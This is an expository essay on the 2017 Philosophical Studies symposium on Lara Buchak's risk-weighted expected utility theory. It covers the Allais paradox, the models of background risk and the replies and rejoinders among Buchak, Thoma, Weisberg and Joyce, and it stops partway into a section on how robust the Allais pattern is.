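# The 2017 Philosophical Studies symposium on Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality

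## Buchak's theory and the Allais choices

Decision theory studies how a person ought to choose when the results are uncertain. Under its orthodox rule, expected utility (EU) theory, each possible outcome gets a number, its utility, for how much the person values it. The person should choose the act with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that this rule is too strict. She holds that two people can agree on how good and how likely every outcome is and still rank two gambles differently because one of them cares more about what happens if things go badly, without either being irrational.

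In September 2017 *Philosophical Studies* published a symposium of four papers on the book (volume 174, issue 9): Buchak's *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (pages 2363–2368), Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg's *Risk writ large* (2369–2384), a commentary by James M. Joyce (2385–2396), and Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2397–2414). All four papers accept that many ordinary people make certain choices that seem to violate EU theory. They disagree about whether those choices are rational and whether Buchak's alternative accounts for them.

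### From expected utility to risk-weighted expected utility

In the précis, Buchak introduces the theory with a choice between a risky start-up and a dull but stable job. If the start-up fails (probability 0.2), the person scrapes by in unpleasant work, with utility 1. Moderate success (0.5) pays the bills but involves long, boring hours, with utility 4. Great success (0.29) brings some wealth and enjoyable days, with utility 6, and amazing success (0.01) brings riches and travel, with utility 7. The stable job also pays the bills and involves long, boring hours, so it has utility 4 for certain. The usual calculation multiplies each utility by its probability and adds the products. The start-up's EU is therefore 0.2 + 2 + 1.74 + 0.07 = 4.01, while the stable job's is 4, so an EU maximizer joins the start-up.

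There is another way to reach 4.01, and the whole theory grows out of it. Begin with the worst outcome and climb. The person is sure of at least utility 1. There is a 0.8 chance of doing better than that by at least 3, a 0.3 chance of a further gain of at least 2, and a 0.01 chance of one more unit on top. Multiply each gain by its chance, and the sum is

1 + 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.01 = 4.01

Nothing has changed except the bookkeeping. In general, let a gamble have outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting at least uᵢ. Then

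EU = u₁ + P₂(u₂ − u₁) + P₃(u₃ − u₂) + … + Pₙ(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Written like this, EU theory amounts to a claim about how much a possible gain should count: exactly in proportion to the chance of getting it. Buchak sees no reason why everyone must weigh gains in that way. One person may care more about what is guaranteed, so that a benefit with a 0.3 chance counts for less than 0.3 of its size; another may be drawn to the upside and count it for more. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) makes room for both with a risk function r, which turns each of those chances into a weight:

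REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1 and must never decrease, so a better chance of a good outcome never makes a gamble worse. If r(p) = p, REU is the same as EU. If r is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as p rises, a benefit counts for proportionally less the less likely it is, and Buchak calls the person risk-avoidant. If r is concave, the person is risk-inclined. The most cautious person considers only the worst case, which means r is 0 for every probability below 1.

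With r(p) = p², the running example of a risk-avoidant function, the start-up comes to

1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10

and the stable job, still worth 4, wins easily. With r(p) = p^0.5, a risk-inclined function, the start-up comes to 4.88 and wins by nearly as much. The utilities and probabilities are the same in both calculations.

### The Allais gambles

The job example shows that the two theories can differ, but an EU theorist could explain a preference for the stable job by assigning different utilities to the outcomes. Buchak needs preferences that no utilities can explain. The economist Maurice Allais published the most famous examples in 1953. In the four gambles below, the prize depends on a draw in which one of three events happens, with probabilities of 89%, 10% and 1%. The gambles are laid out as in Briggs's (2015) review of *Risk and Rationality*, but relabelled and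 with Allais's sums of money in place of general prizes.

| Gamble | 89% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people choose A, the safe million, over B, but many of the same people choose C over D. They reason that C and D will both probably leave them with nothing and offer nearly the same chance of winning, so they may as well try for the larger prize in C. Choosing B over A, however, would mean risking a guaranteed fortune.

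Now look down the 89% column. A and B pay the same there, and so do C and D. Under EU theory the shared part adds the same amount to both sides of a comparison, so it drops out. Preferring A to B then comes to

0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0)

and preferring C to D comes to

0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0) > 0.11 × u($1 million)

These contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. The Allais preferences violate the independence axiom, also known as the sure-thing principle. Under this axiom, a part that two options share should not affect which of them is preferred. Without the 89% column, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between D and C.

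REU theory can accommodate the Allais choices. In the book, Buchak gives $0, $1 million and $5 million the utilities 0, 1 and 2. Thoma and Weisberg list the values that result with r(p) = p²: 1 for A, 0.9901 for B, 0.02 for C and 0.0121 for D. A therefore ranks above B, and C above D, though A exceeds B by less than a hundredth of the utility of $1 million.

The reversal occurs because r(p) = p² gives different weights to the same one-percentage-point loss. Moving from A to B lowers the chance of getting at least $1 million from 1 to 0.99, and moving from D to C lowers it from 0.11 to 0.10. The first loss carries a weight of 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, and the second carries only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021, about a ninth as much. In return, the person gets the same thing both times, a 10% chance of having $5 million instead of $1 million, which carries a weight of 0.01.

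With this risk function, a person has the Allais preferences exactly when $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million, both measured from $0. If u($0) = 0 and u($1 million) = 1, as before, and k is the utility of $5 million, the return is worth 0.01(k − 1). The person prefers A to B when this is less than 0.0199, so k must be below 2.99, and prefers C to D when it is more than 0.0021, so k must be above 1.21. Under EU theory, no utilities produce the Allais preferences, because k would have to be both below and above 1.1.

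Buchak states the general condition in the replies, which is that the risk function r must be convex and the utility ratio must lie between two values that r determines. The convexity requirement is slightly too strong. A footnote to Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs*, an article drawn largely from the book, makes clear that the inequalities require only that r rise by less between 0.10 and 0.11 than between 0.99 and 1. Every strictly convex function meets that requirement, but so do some that are convex only near certainty. The Allais preferences are therefore evidence that a person gives extra weight to the last step to certainty, but weaker evidence about their attitude to risk at other probabilities.

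### Risk attitudes and the utility of money

An EU theorist can explain caution by saying that each further dollar is worth less than the one before. The utilities 0, 1 and 2 already reflect this, since five times the money is worth only twice as much. Buchak claims that there is a second source of caution, which EU theory fails to distinguish from the first. In her example, Alice and Bob would both rather have $50 than a coin-flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but prefers to be sure of getting something. To represent Bob's preference, EU theory must give him a curved utility function like Alice's, which misrepresents his reason. REU theory can keep his utility linear and represent his caution with r instead. If r(p) = p², the coin-flip is worth $25 to him.

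Someone who thinks that utility merely summarizes preferences may be untroubled by this, since a summary need not match Bob's reasons. Buchak replies that a wrong reason leads to wrong predictions, as in an example from the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose that a person turns down, at any level of wealth, a coin-flip between losing $100 and gaining $110. If diminishing utility is the whole explanation, that person must also turn down a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large. Hardly anyone would do that. Rabin's result is good evidence that diminishing utility does not explain everyday caution, but it does not settle whether the rest of that caution is rational.

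Buchak places REU in an existing family of "rank-dependent" theories, which weight outcomes by their rank. John Quiggin proposed anticipated utility in 1982, Menahem Yaari proposed the dual theory of choice in 1987, and David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa developed Choquet expected utility in the same decade. The formulas are similar, and their differences matter mostly to philosophers. Quiggin takes the probabilities as given, while Schmeidler and Gilboa attach weights directly to events without using probabilities. Buchak starts with a person's degrees of belief and applies a risk function to them, which keeps how likely the person thinks an event is separate from how much weight they give it.

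### The argument of the book

In the précis, Buchak makes the book's case in four steps. She first uses examples, including the Allais gambles, to show that some preferences that violate EU theory seem reasonable and come from consistent reasoning about means and ends. She then gives a representation theorem that ties the REU formula to axioms about preference. Third, she argues that REU maximization is not EU maximization with more complicated outcomes. Finally, she defends REU maximizers against charges of irrationality. The commentators concentrate on the first and last steps. Thoma and Weisberg question whether the theory still yields the Allais preferences once the rest of a person's life is uncertain too. Joyce offers another explanation of why people have those preferences, and argues that REU maximizers will pass up sure money. Both commentaries say little about the two middle steps,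 though the rest of the debate depends on them.

The examples reflect Buchak's view that choosing takes more than settling how much one values various ends and how likely each act is to bring them about. A person must also decide how to trade the certainty of something fairly good against the possibility of something very good. On the orthodox picture, the choice already follows from the person's values and probabilities, because EU theory requires everyone to go by the average. Buchak thinks that people may make this trade-off for themselves, just as they may choose their own ends, and that anyone who insists on the average needs to argue for it.

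A representation theorem for expected utility shows that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Buchak proves the counterpart for REU from strictly weaker axioms. In her theorem, the probabilities and the risk function are unique, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Because the theorem starts from preferences alone, one need not believe that people have a risk function in their heads, and the two camps can instead argue about which axioms a rational person must obey.

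Four axioms are common to both lists, among them that preferences are complete and transitive. The difference lies mainly in one called Unrestricted Tradeoff Consistency, which does the work of independence in the EU list. Suppose that a coin is about to be tossed, and that for some person an extra $10 on heads exactly makes up for losing $20 on tails in three cases:

- $10 on heads and $150 on tails is as good as $0 and $170;
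- $110 on heads and $150 on tails is as good as $100 and $170;
- $10 on heads and $50 on tails is as good as $0 and $70.

The first two cases show that going from $0 to $10 and going from $100 to $110 are equal improvements for this person. The axiom requires them to be equal everywhere, so given the third case, $110 on heads and $50 on tails must be as good as $100 on heads and $70 on tails. But a person who values money linearly and has r(½) = ⅓ accepts the first three trades and refuses this one, because the first gamble is worth $70 to them and the second is worth $80. The extra $10 counts twice as much on the worse side of the coin as on the better side, and heads is the worse side in the three accepted trades but the better side in this one.

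Buchak replaces this axiom with two weaker conditions. The first, Comonotonic Tradeoff Consistency, applies the same requirement only among gambles that rank the events in the same order from worst to best. It allows the Allais choices because B pays less in the 1% event than in the 89% event, while D pays more in the 1% event. The second, Strong Comparative Probability, keeps beliefs about which event is more likely from varying with the prizes. If you would rather have the better of two prizes depend on one event than on another, you must have the same preference whatever the prizes are. Without this condition, a person who gives extra weight to bad outcomes might just be a pessimist who thinks an event is more likely because its outcome would be bad.

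An EU theorist can try to accommodate the Allais preferences by enriching the outcomes, so that $0 after passing up a sure million counts as a different, worse outcome than plain $0. Richard Pettigrew (2014), in *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, found a systematic way to do this. He assigns utilities to pairs of an outcome and the act that led to it, and scales them by the risk function, so that every REU maximizer becomes an EU maximizer. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, grants that the construction is consistent but argues that the new utilities muddle two attitudes together. In one example, the best outcome of a gamble gets the lowest new utility, and moving only the zero point of the original scale changes the order.

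That leaves the defence of REU maximizers, which faces a strong argument for independence. Arif Ahmed, in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, puts it as a principle of dominance. Take A and B again, with r(p) = p² and utilities 0, 1 and 2. If the 89% event happens, the two pay the same. If it does not, A is a sure million, worth 1, and B is a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, worth 1.65. So B is better in one case and no worse in the other, yet the person prefers A. Buchak responds by accepting dominance only at the finest level of description, where B is worse in one case: in the 1% event it pays nothing and A pays a million. Ahmed doubts that dominance can be limited in this way. Suppose you prefer lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y, and someone offers you a choice between getting X if a coin lands heads and getting Y if it lands heads, with the same fee on tails either way. It seems obvious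 that you should choose the offer with X, but the finest-level principle does not imply this, since each ticket is itself a gamble and X may lose where Y wins. Buchak has to say that the coin can make a difference, because it changes the overall spread of outcomes. This is a real drawback, and it follows directly from letting the worth of a prospect depend on the larger gamble it is part of, which is also how the theory accommodates the Allais preferences.

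## Numerical models of the Allais choices with an uncertain life

Thoma and Weisberg build their objection to REU theory on the point that a prospect's value can depend on how much of the larger gamble around it one counts. They start with a gamble that yields utility 0, 1 or 2, each with probability one third. With r(p) = p², its REU is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. A coarser description merges the two lower outcomes into one, an even chance of 0 or 1. That merged outcome has an REU of (1/2)² = 1/4, so the coarser gamble yields 1/4 with probability two thirds and 2 with probability one third. Its REU is 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9, a fifth lower than before, although the prizes and their chances are the same. Under EU theory, the merged outcome is worth 1/2 and the whole gamble is worth 1 on either description.

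REU theory is therefore partition-sensitive. Buchak accepts in the book that it applies only to the grand-world problem, in which outcomes specify everything the person cares about. The usual calculation for the Allais gambles does not meet that standard, because it treats $1 million as a final outcome. A person who likes A because it is safe evaluates risk locally, by considering only the gamble on offer. REU theory requires a global evaluation, over everything that might still happen in that person's life, and the person may no longer prefer A when evaluating risk that way.

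Briggs had already objected that partition sensitivity rules out an everyday shortcut. In Briggs's example, someone is deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping, which may contain the additive E212. An EU maximizer can replace all the cursed cases with their average and consider the others separately. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak answers that an REU maximizer can do something similar if the merged cases are adjacent in the ranking from worst to best. Every cursed case is worse than every uncursed one, so the cursed cases as a group are equivalent to some fixed sure amount. The cases with a topping are scattered through the ranking, so no fixed amount can replace them.

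In the gamble with thirds, the two lower outcomes are together equivalent to a sure 3/8, however good the top prize is. If the other outcome were instead worse than both, they would be equivalent to only 1/4. Buchak grants that REU maximizers have fewer simplifications available, but thinks the ones that remain are the ones people find natural. This helps little when the prizes are money. Some lives with an extra $1 million go worse than some lives without it, so sorting outcomes by prize does not group those that are adjacent in value.

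### A safe million as a gamble

Someone who takes gamble A is sure to get the money, but illness, a lawsuit or a market crash could still wipe out the benefit, and their life could also go much better than expected. Thoma and Weisberg model this background risk by treating the utility of a life without winnings as normally distributed, with mean 0 and spread σ. Winning $1 million raises the mean to 1, and winning $5 million raises it to 2. Gamble A is then a single normal distribution with mean 1, while B is a mixture of three, with means 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 1%, 89% and 10%. To value such mixtures, they extend the REU formula to continuous distributions, and they check the results against a version with 101 separate utility levels.

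They begin with σ = 0.2, which they consider too small to be realistic, but they choose it to be charitable to Buchak. With r(p) = p², the values are as follows.

| Gamble | Money as the final outcome | Uncertain life, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| D | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

B now ranks above A, and C still ranks above D. An EU maximizer with the same utilities would have these preferences, so the Allais pattern has disappeared.

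Because the risk function squares probabilities, the reason can be worked out without a computer. If p is the chance that a life reaches some level of utility, p² is the chance that two independent draws both reach it. REU is therefore the expected utility of the worse of two draws. When both draws come from one bell curve, the worse one lies on average σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, below the centre. A's utility follows a single bell curve centred on 1, so its REU is 1 − σ/√π.

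In B, the two draws come from the same curve with probability 0.01² + 0.89² + 0.1² = 0.8022. Otherwise they come from different curves, which barely overlap at σ = 0.2, so the draw with the smaller prize is almost always the worse one and the luck in the rest of life averages out. B is worth about 0.9901 − 0.8022σ/√π. Background risk therefore lowers the value of A by the full σ/√π and the value of B by only about four fifths of that. In effect, the same uncertain million is equivalent to a sure 0.887 in A and 0.908 in B.

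A's original lead was 0.0099, so A stays ahead only if 0.1978σ/√π is less than 0.0099, which requires σ to be below about 0.089. C and D lose nearly equal amounts (0.82σ/√π and 0.8042σ/√π), and C stays ahead of D.

### What it takes to recover the pattern

A more cautious person might still choose A. Thoma and Weisberg therefore tried risk functions of the form r(p) = pˣ, with exponents x from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.01. At σ = 0.2, A overtakes B only at exponents above 2.57, and D has already overtaken C by that point. Larger spreads make the Allais preferences harder to obtain, since with r(p) = p², B's lead over A grows steadily as σ rises from 0.2 to 1. Smaller spreads do allow these preferences. The last column below gives the chance, for each spread, that a life with the $1 million turns out no better than the average life without it.

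| Spread σ | Exponents that give the Allais preferences | Chance that the million leaves life no better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.05 to almost 2.9 | less than 1 in 10²³ |
| 0.15 | a range within 2.2 to 2.7 | about 1 in 76 billion |
| 0.19 | a range within 2.5 to 2.6 | about 1 in 14 million |
| 0.20 | none | about 1 in 3.5 million |

Thoma and Weisberg think σ = 0.1 is unrealistically low, because no one can be that sure that misfortune will not cancel out a windfall. At σ = 0.19, they object that the model yields the Allais preferences only if the risk function's exponent falls within a range 0.1 wide. Preferences that common should not depend on so narrow a range.

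The exponents are also high. Even with p², a person who values money linearly turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. With an exponent of 2.5, the prize must reach about $466 before the person accepts, and with p³ even $699 is too little. Whether this is absurd depends on what one thinks the risk function is for. A defender could accept such caution about large sums, but the function applies to probabilities, so the same caution extends to small stakes.

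Thoma and Weisberg point out that equal spreads are unrealistic in one respect. A person with $1 million in the bank is less exposed to life's setbacks, so σ should perhaps shrink as the prize grows. They tried spreads of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three prizes, and B still beats A when r(p) = p². (The values in their footnote are for an equal spread of 0.1, but the spreads they name give 0.887 for A and 0.900 for B, so B is still ahead.) In a wider search, with spreads from 0.1 to 1 and exponents from 1 to 4, Allais preferences appeared only for exponents between 2.1 and 2.7, and only with very small spreads for the two larger prizes. They add that producing Allais preferences this way would prove little, because the model would favour A on the grounds that rich people lead steadier lives, whereas people choose A because they are sure to get a million.

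### Buchak's first reply and the rejoinder

Buchak offers two replies. The first changes the model in two ways. The second does not rely on the numbers, and holds that the Allais choices are thought experiments in which money stands for something final.

She first says that the utility of 2 for $5 million was only an illustration, and that she thinks it is too high for most people. She compares this with the logarithm of total wealth, under which $5 million is worth less than twice as much as $1 million to anyone who starts with less than about $340,000. At σ = 0.1, r(p) = p² gives the Allais preferences if $5 million has 1.3 times the utility of $1 million, but not if it has twice the utility.

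However, a ratio of 1.3 is hard to defend on Buchak's own example. On a logarithmic scale, it fits someone whose initial wealth is about $5,000, while someone with $50,000 has a ratio of 1.52. It also barely produces the Allais preferences. Making $5 million less attractive strengthens the preference for A over B but weakens the preference for C over D. At a spread of σ = 0.1, C leads D by less than 0.00001, and by σ = 0.102, D ranks above C. The more realistic 1.52 would have suited her argument better, since it gives the Allais preferences up to a spread of about 0.13. Even at that spread, the chance that the million leaves life no better is around 1 in 100 trillion, and Buchak concedes that lowering the ratio does not remove this problem.

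Her second change is meant to remove it. She argues that money provides security by making the worst lives less likely, not by narrowing the range of possible lives, which it may well widen. She therefore replaces the bell curves with skewed ones. Lives with $1 million or $5 million cluster around a high value with a long tail of worse possibilities, and lives with no winnings cluster around a low value with a long tail of better ones. With a skew setting of 5 for $0 and −5 for the two larger prizes, a ratio of 1.3 and r(p) = p², she recovers the Allais preferences at what she takes to be a spread of 0.17. A life with the million then has a 0.003 chance of falling below 0.5, and a life without it has the same chance of rising above 0.5.

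In their rejoinder, *No escape from Allais* (2019, in print 2020), Thoma and Weisberg point out a technical mistake. The 0.17 is the scale parameter of the skewed distribution, not its standard deviation. The two are equal when the curve is symmetric, but skewing the curve narrows it, and the true standard deviation is 0.106, almost the same as the 0.1 that Buchak had agreed was too small. The skew also moves the averages, so that $5 million is on average worth 1.41 times as much as $1 million, not 1.3 times, with both measured from $0.

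Thoma and Weisberg also reply that the 0.003 figures measure the wrong thing. Their complaint concerned the chance that a life with $1 million turns out no better than the life one would expect without it. In the skewed model that chance is about 3.4 in 10 million. They note that Weisberg is some 4,000 times more likely to die prematurely in the coming year. The skew also worsens the model's estimate of the chance that a life with $1 million turns out at least as good as one would expect with $5 million, lowering it from 0.0013 with symmetric curves to about 5 in a billion.

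They find no reason for the skew either. A million dollars makes very bad lives less likely and very good ones more likely, and moving a symmetric curve to the right already captures both effects. Buchak would need evidence that the effects are unequal. She admits that all these models are speculative, since nobody knows how people with Allais preferences picture the sums involved.

The correction about σ refutes the claim of a wider spread, but the skew does let REU theory accommodate the Allais preferences at a level of risk where it previously could not. The chance of ruin is now 3.4 in 10 million, slightly higher than in the symmetric model at σ = 0.2, where no exponent works. This is still far below any realistic chance of ruin.

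### Calibration with fixed wealth

Later work challenges the theory in the opposite case, where a person has the Allais preferences but faces no background risk, by examining what else that person must prefer. Yu (2026) proves a calibration theorem for REU in *Deliberation, Learning Conditional Probability, and Risk*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland. Like Rabin's argument against EU, it shows that a modest preference commits a person to an absurd one.

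Suppose first that utility is linear in money. Choosing A over B then requires 1 − r(0.99) to be more than 4r(0.1), because B adds a 1% chance of missing out on the $1 million and a 10% chance of getting $4 million more. If r is convex at small probabilities, r(0.1) is more than ten times r(0.01), so 1 − r(0.99) is more than 40 times r(0.01). Now suppose the same person is offered a gamble with a 1% chance of losing some amount, a 1% chance of winning another, and no change otherwise. The loss has weight 1 − r(0.99) and the gain has weight r(0.01), so the person refuses unless the gain is more than 40 times the loss.

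Diminishing utility could partly explain A. To rule this out, Yu considers utility functions under which people's attitudes to gaining or losing a given proportion of their wealth don't depend on how rich they are. For someone with $5 million, the factor of 40 again holds for any loss above $256,805, about 5% of their wealth. Below that amount, the guaranteed factor can be much smaller. For a loss of $130,000, it is only about 1.6 under one admissible combination of utility and risk functions. The threshold also depends on wealth. For someone with $1 million, it is about $183,000, and a person who could lose 18% of their wealth might reasonably ask for a great deal in return.

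Yu accepts that whether 40 is too much is a matter of intuition, but points out that a top prize of $10 million would raise it to 90. The running example, r(p) = p², is more extreme than this lower bound. If winning and losing each have probability p, the gain in utility must exceed the loss by a factor of 2/p − 1, which is 3 when p is 50% and 199 when p is 1%. Yu finds this dependence on p suspicious, since winning is as likely as losing in both cases. If anything, one might expect people to demand less when probably nothing will happen.

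Economists had earlier results of this kind. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to theories of choice in general. Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues, in *Is There a Plausible Theory for Decision under Risk?*, derive testable versions for theories that transform probabilities, including rank-dependent utility. According to Yu, Safra and Segal's theorem covering REU applies only when initial wealth is uncertain, whereas the new theorem holds for a person who knows their exact wealth.

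Buchak's defenders can reply that a person with fixed wealth and no other uncertainty faces a small-world problem, while REU theory is about the grand world. Smooth background risk makes an REU maximizer nearly neutral towards gambles that are small relative to that risk, so the extreme demands weaken. But background risk weakens the preference for A in the same way.

### Background risk and stochastic dominance

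Thoma and Weisberg searched only power functions and bell curves, and they allow that other shapes might do better. Two general results limit how much better other shapes could do. Both rely on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. REU theory never ranks a dominated option above the one that dominates it, because r never decreases.

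Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, prove that with plausible background risk, no theory can combine respect for dominance, attention to that risk and aversion to small favourable gambles. The result covers rank-dependent utility, the family of theories that includes REU. In an example from the paper's 2020 version, anyone who respects dominance must accept an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 if they face independent background risk with exponential tails and a standard deviation of just $200. Christian Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, shows that an option with a higher expected value dominates its rival once background uncertainty is great enough.

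The same thing can happen to the Allais gambles. If the utilities stay at 0, 1 and 2 but lives vary according to a double exponential distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve, then B dominates A and C dominates D once the standard deviation reaches about 0.61. No risk function can then rank A above B. At that standard deviation, a life with the million has a 1 in 20 chance of being no better than the average life without it. With bell curves the dominance is never complete, because their tails are so thin that B always carries a greater chance of the very worst lives.

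How much this matters depends on how uncertain people's lives are. Tarsney argues that agents who care about the total value in the world face the necessary uncertainty, because that total is far less predictable than one person's fortunes. A spread of 0.61 is three times the figure Thoma and Weisberg assumed, which they consider much too low.

Someone who wants to keep the preference for A could instead give up global evaluation. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) models people who first reduce a gamble to the sure amount they would accept for it, given their background wealth, and then combine that amount with that wealth. If such people used REU only in the first step, they would again prefer A to B. In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen similarly argued that agents may decide for themselves where to stop describing outcomes.

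Thoma and Weisberg object that the stopping point would then change from one choice to another, since the same person will care about interest rates or illness when other choices make them relevant. They also reject local REU as a shortcut for people who cannot consider their whole lives. Buchak says that, on plausible assumptions, EU and REU maximizers choose almost alike in the grand world. Local EU calculations agree with global EU calculations, so they would approximate global REU calculations better than local REU calculations do.

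## What people's choices and reasons show

In a second reply to Thoma and Weisberg, Buchak sets aside the models of uncertain lives. She argues that the Allais problem is a thought experiment, so anyone who answers it has to accept its terms. In the trolley problem, a person has to decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Someone who answers that they would jump onto the tracks themselves has not accepted those terms. Likewise, a person choosing between A and B should treat the $1 million as a stand-in for something valuable in itself, and ignore the chance that life with it turns out badly. The simple calculation, which ranks A above B, is then the correct grand-world calculation for the situation they are imagining.

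She offers two pieces of evidence that people take the problem this way. Those who choose A typically explain that it risks nothing, which would be an odd thing to say of a gamble over possible lives. The same pattern appears when the prizes are grades or health outcomes, which are less obviously a means to something else than money is.

Buchak adds that her argument still holds even if people are wrong to treat the million as a final outcome. Hardly anyone will ever face the Allais gambles, so they matter for the reasoning they bring out. That reasoning is sound if the million is a final outcome, and REU theory captures it. If the million is really a further gamble, people are applying sound reasoning to a case it does not fit, and a theory of rational choice need not reproduce their preferences.

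Thoma and Weisberg argue in their rejoinder that final goods do not make a problem simple. Someone who wins a beautiful holiday still has about a 20-in-a-million chance of dying each day, and even people on their deathbeds are unsure what will become of the things they care about. To face the simple problem, a person would have to imagine that nothing else they value is uncertain or ever will be. Under the usual wording, people are not asked to imagine this, but seem to be asked how good it would be to add a sum of money to their actual lives.

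Buchak set out to defend ordinary cautious people, but if they choose in life as they do in the thought experiment, her REU theory implies that they are irrational too. Thoma and Weisberg therefore challenge its defenders to find common decisions for which REU and EU have significantly different implications. They also ask why anyone should trust the intuition about the simple problem, since people would presumably give the same answer to the complex one, where both sides agree that it is wrong.

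The practical challenge is the stronger of these objections. A person who overlooks background risk is mistaken about their situation but may still weigh risks well, since even a sound principle gives wrong answers when someone misdescribes the case. One could find out which mistake people make by reminding them of everything else that might go wrong and asking again. If they still preferred A, they would be valuing the guarantee of the money itself, and global REU would not represent their reasons. None of the experiments described below includes this test.

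### Losses and the status quo

James Joyce doubts that the pattern calls for a new theory of risk. As Buchak summarizes his commentary, he explains it by combining EU maximization with two psychological tendencies that both of them consider irrational. Loss aversion is giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The endowment effect is valuing something more because one sees it as one's own, as when people demand more for a mug they have just received than they would have paid for it. Both depend on what a person takes as the status quo, which can change with how a problem is set up. When a million is guaranteed, people tend to think of it as already theirs, so ending up with $0 in gamble B feels like losing a million. C and D guarantee nothing, so their prizes look like pure gains.

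A simple model shows how much loss aversion this explanation requires. Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and k, and let losses count λ times as much as gains. Measured from a status quo of $1 million, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.10(k − 1) − 0.01λ, so the person prefers A when k is below 1 + λ/10. Measured from $0, C beats D when k is above 1.1. Experimenters often estimate λ at around 2, in which case the person has both preferences only if k is between 1.1 and 1.2. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, k is 1.2 for someone who owns about $320. If k is 2, as in the book, losses would have to count more than ten times as much as gains. Joyce's explanation requires less loss aversion if the extra $4 million also seems less valuable to people who already feel like millionaires, but ordinary loss aversion is not enough by itself.

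It is also debatable whether every shift in the status quo is a mistake. Armendt (2014), in *On Risk and Rationality*, accepts that framing often fixes reference points in clearly irrational ways, but holds that a rational theory may still distinguish gains from losses. In the Allais case, a person offered A can have the million just by choosing it, so someone who counts $0 as a loss is responding to a real difference between the two choices, not only to their wording. If that response is reasonable, Joyce's explanation would excuse the Allais preferences instead of debunking them, but the value of an outcome would then depend on what else was on offer.

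The two tendencies need not occur together either. In *Caution and Reference Effects*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024) model people who choose cautiously because they are unsure how to trade one good against another. The model produces an endowment effect even when gains and losses count equally. It also produces the certainty effect, the special attraction of sure outcomes that draws people to A. Any loss aversion it implies for risky choices is unrelated to the endowment effect. A single cautious attitude could therefore explain patterns that Joyce attributes to separate errors, though the model does not show whether such caution is rational.

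### The reasons people give

Buchak does not dispute that Joyce's two tendencies could produce the Allais preferences. She answers that different people may have the same preferences for different reasons, and that one has to ask them what their reasons are. Adam Oliver did so in 2003, using health outcomes instead of money. Of his 38 participants, 14 showed the Allais pattern, and seven of these explained both of their choices. Two of the seven gave reasons that suggest rank-dependent weighting, meaning that they cared more about what happens in the worse cases. Two gave reasons that suggest a shifting status quo, and three gave a mixture.

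These numbers show that both kinds of reasoning exist, but they are far too small to show which is more common. The reasons that fit Joyce's account also fit anticipated regret or disappointment. Of the 20 participants who violated EU, six did so in some way other than the Allais pattern.

In an earlier experiment, in 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave participants the two Allais choices and then asked them to pick the more logical of two prepared answers. One defended choices that satisfy independence. The other gave the usual argument for choosing A and C, which is safety in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. About 40% of participants chose A and C, but 80% picked the argument for doing so. In a second version, which described the options in more qualitative terms, about the same share chose A and C, but only 50% picked that argument.

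So at least 40% of the first group endorsed an argument for choices they had not made. This helps Buchak's case because it suggests that the reasoning appeals even to people who do not act on it. But the reasoning lost much of its appeal when it was presented differently, so the 80% figure is a poor measure of considered opinion.

Other evidence concerns the distinction between valuing money and weighing risk. In 2007, Mohammed Abdellaoui, Carolina Barrios and Peter Wakker asked people how much different sums were worth to them, and separately observed their choices between gambles. The utilities people reported agreed with those inferred from their choices using rank-dependent theory, but not with those inferred using EU theory. One would expect this if many people resemble Bob, who values each dollar equally and still prefers a sure $50. It is not evidence against Joyce, however, since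 people may both weight probabilities and dislike losses. In a 2000 survey of the field, Chris Starmer concluded that the evidence for both is strong.

### How robust the pattern is

The argument so far assumes that the Allais pattern is widespread. Thoma and Weisberg, citing a 2012 study by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, also describe such caution as ordinary and widespread, so they object to explaining it with a finely tuned risk function.

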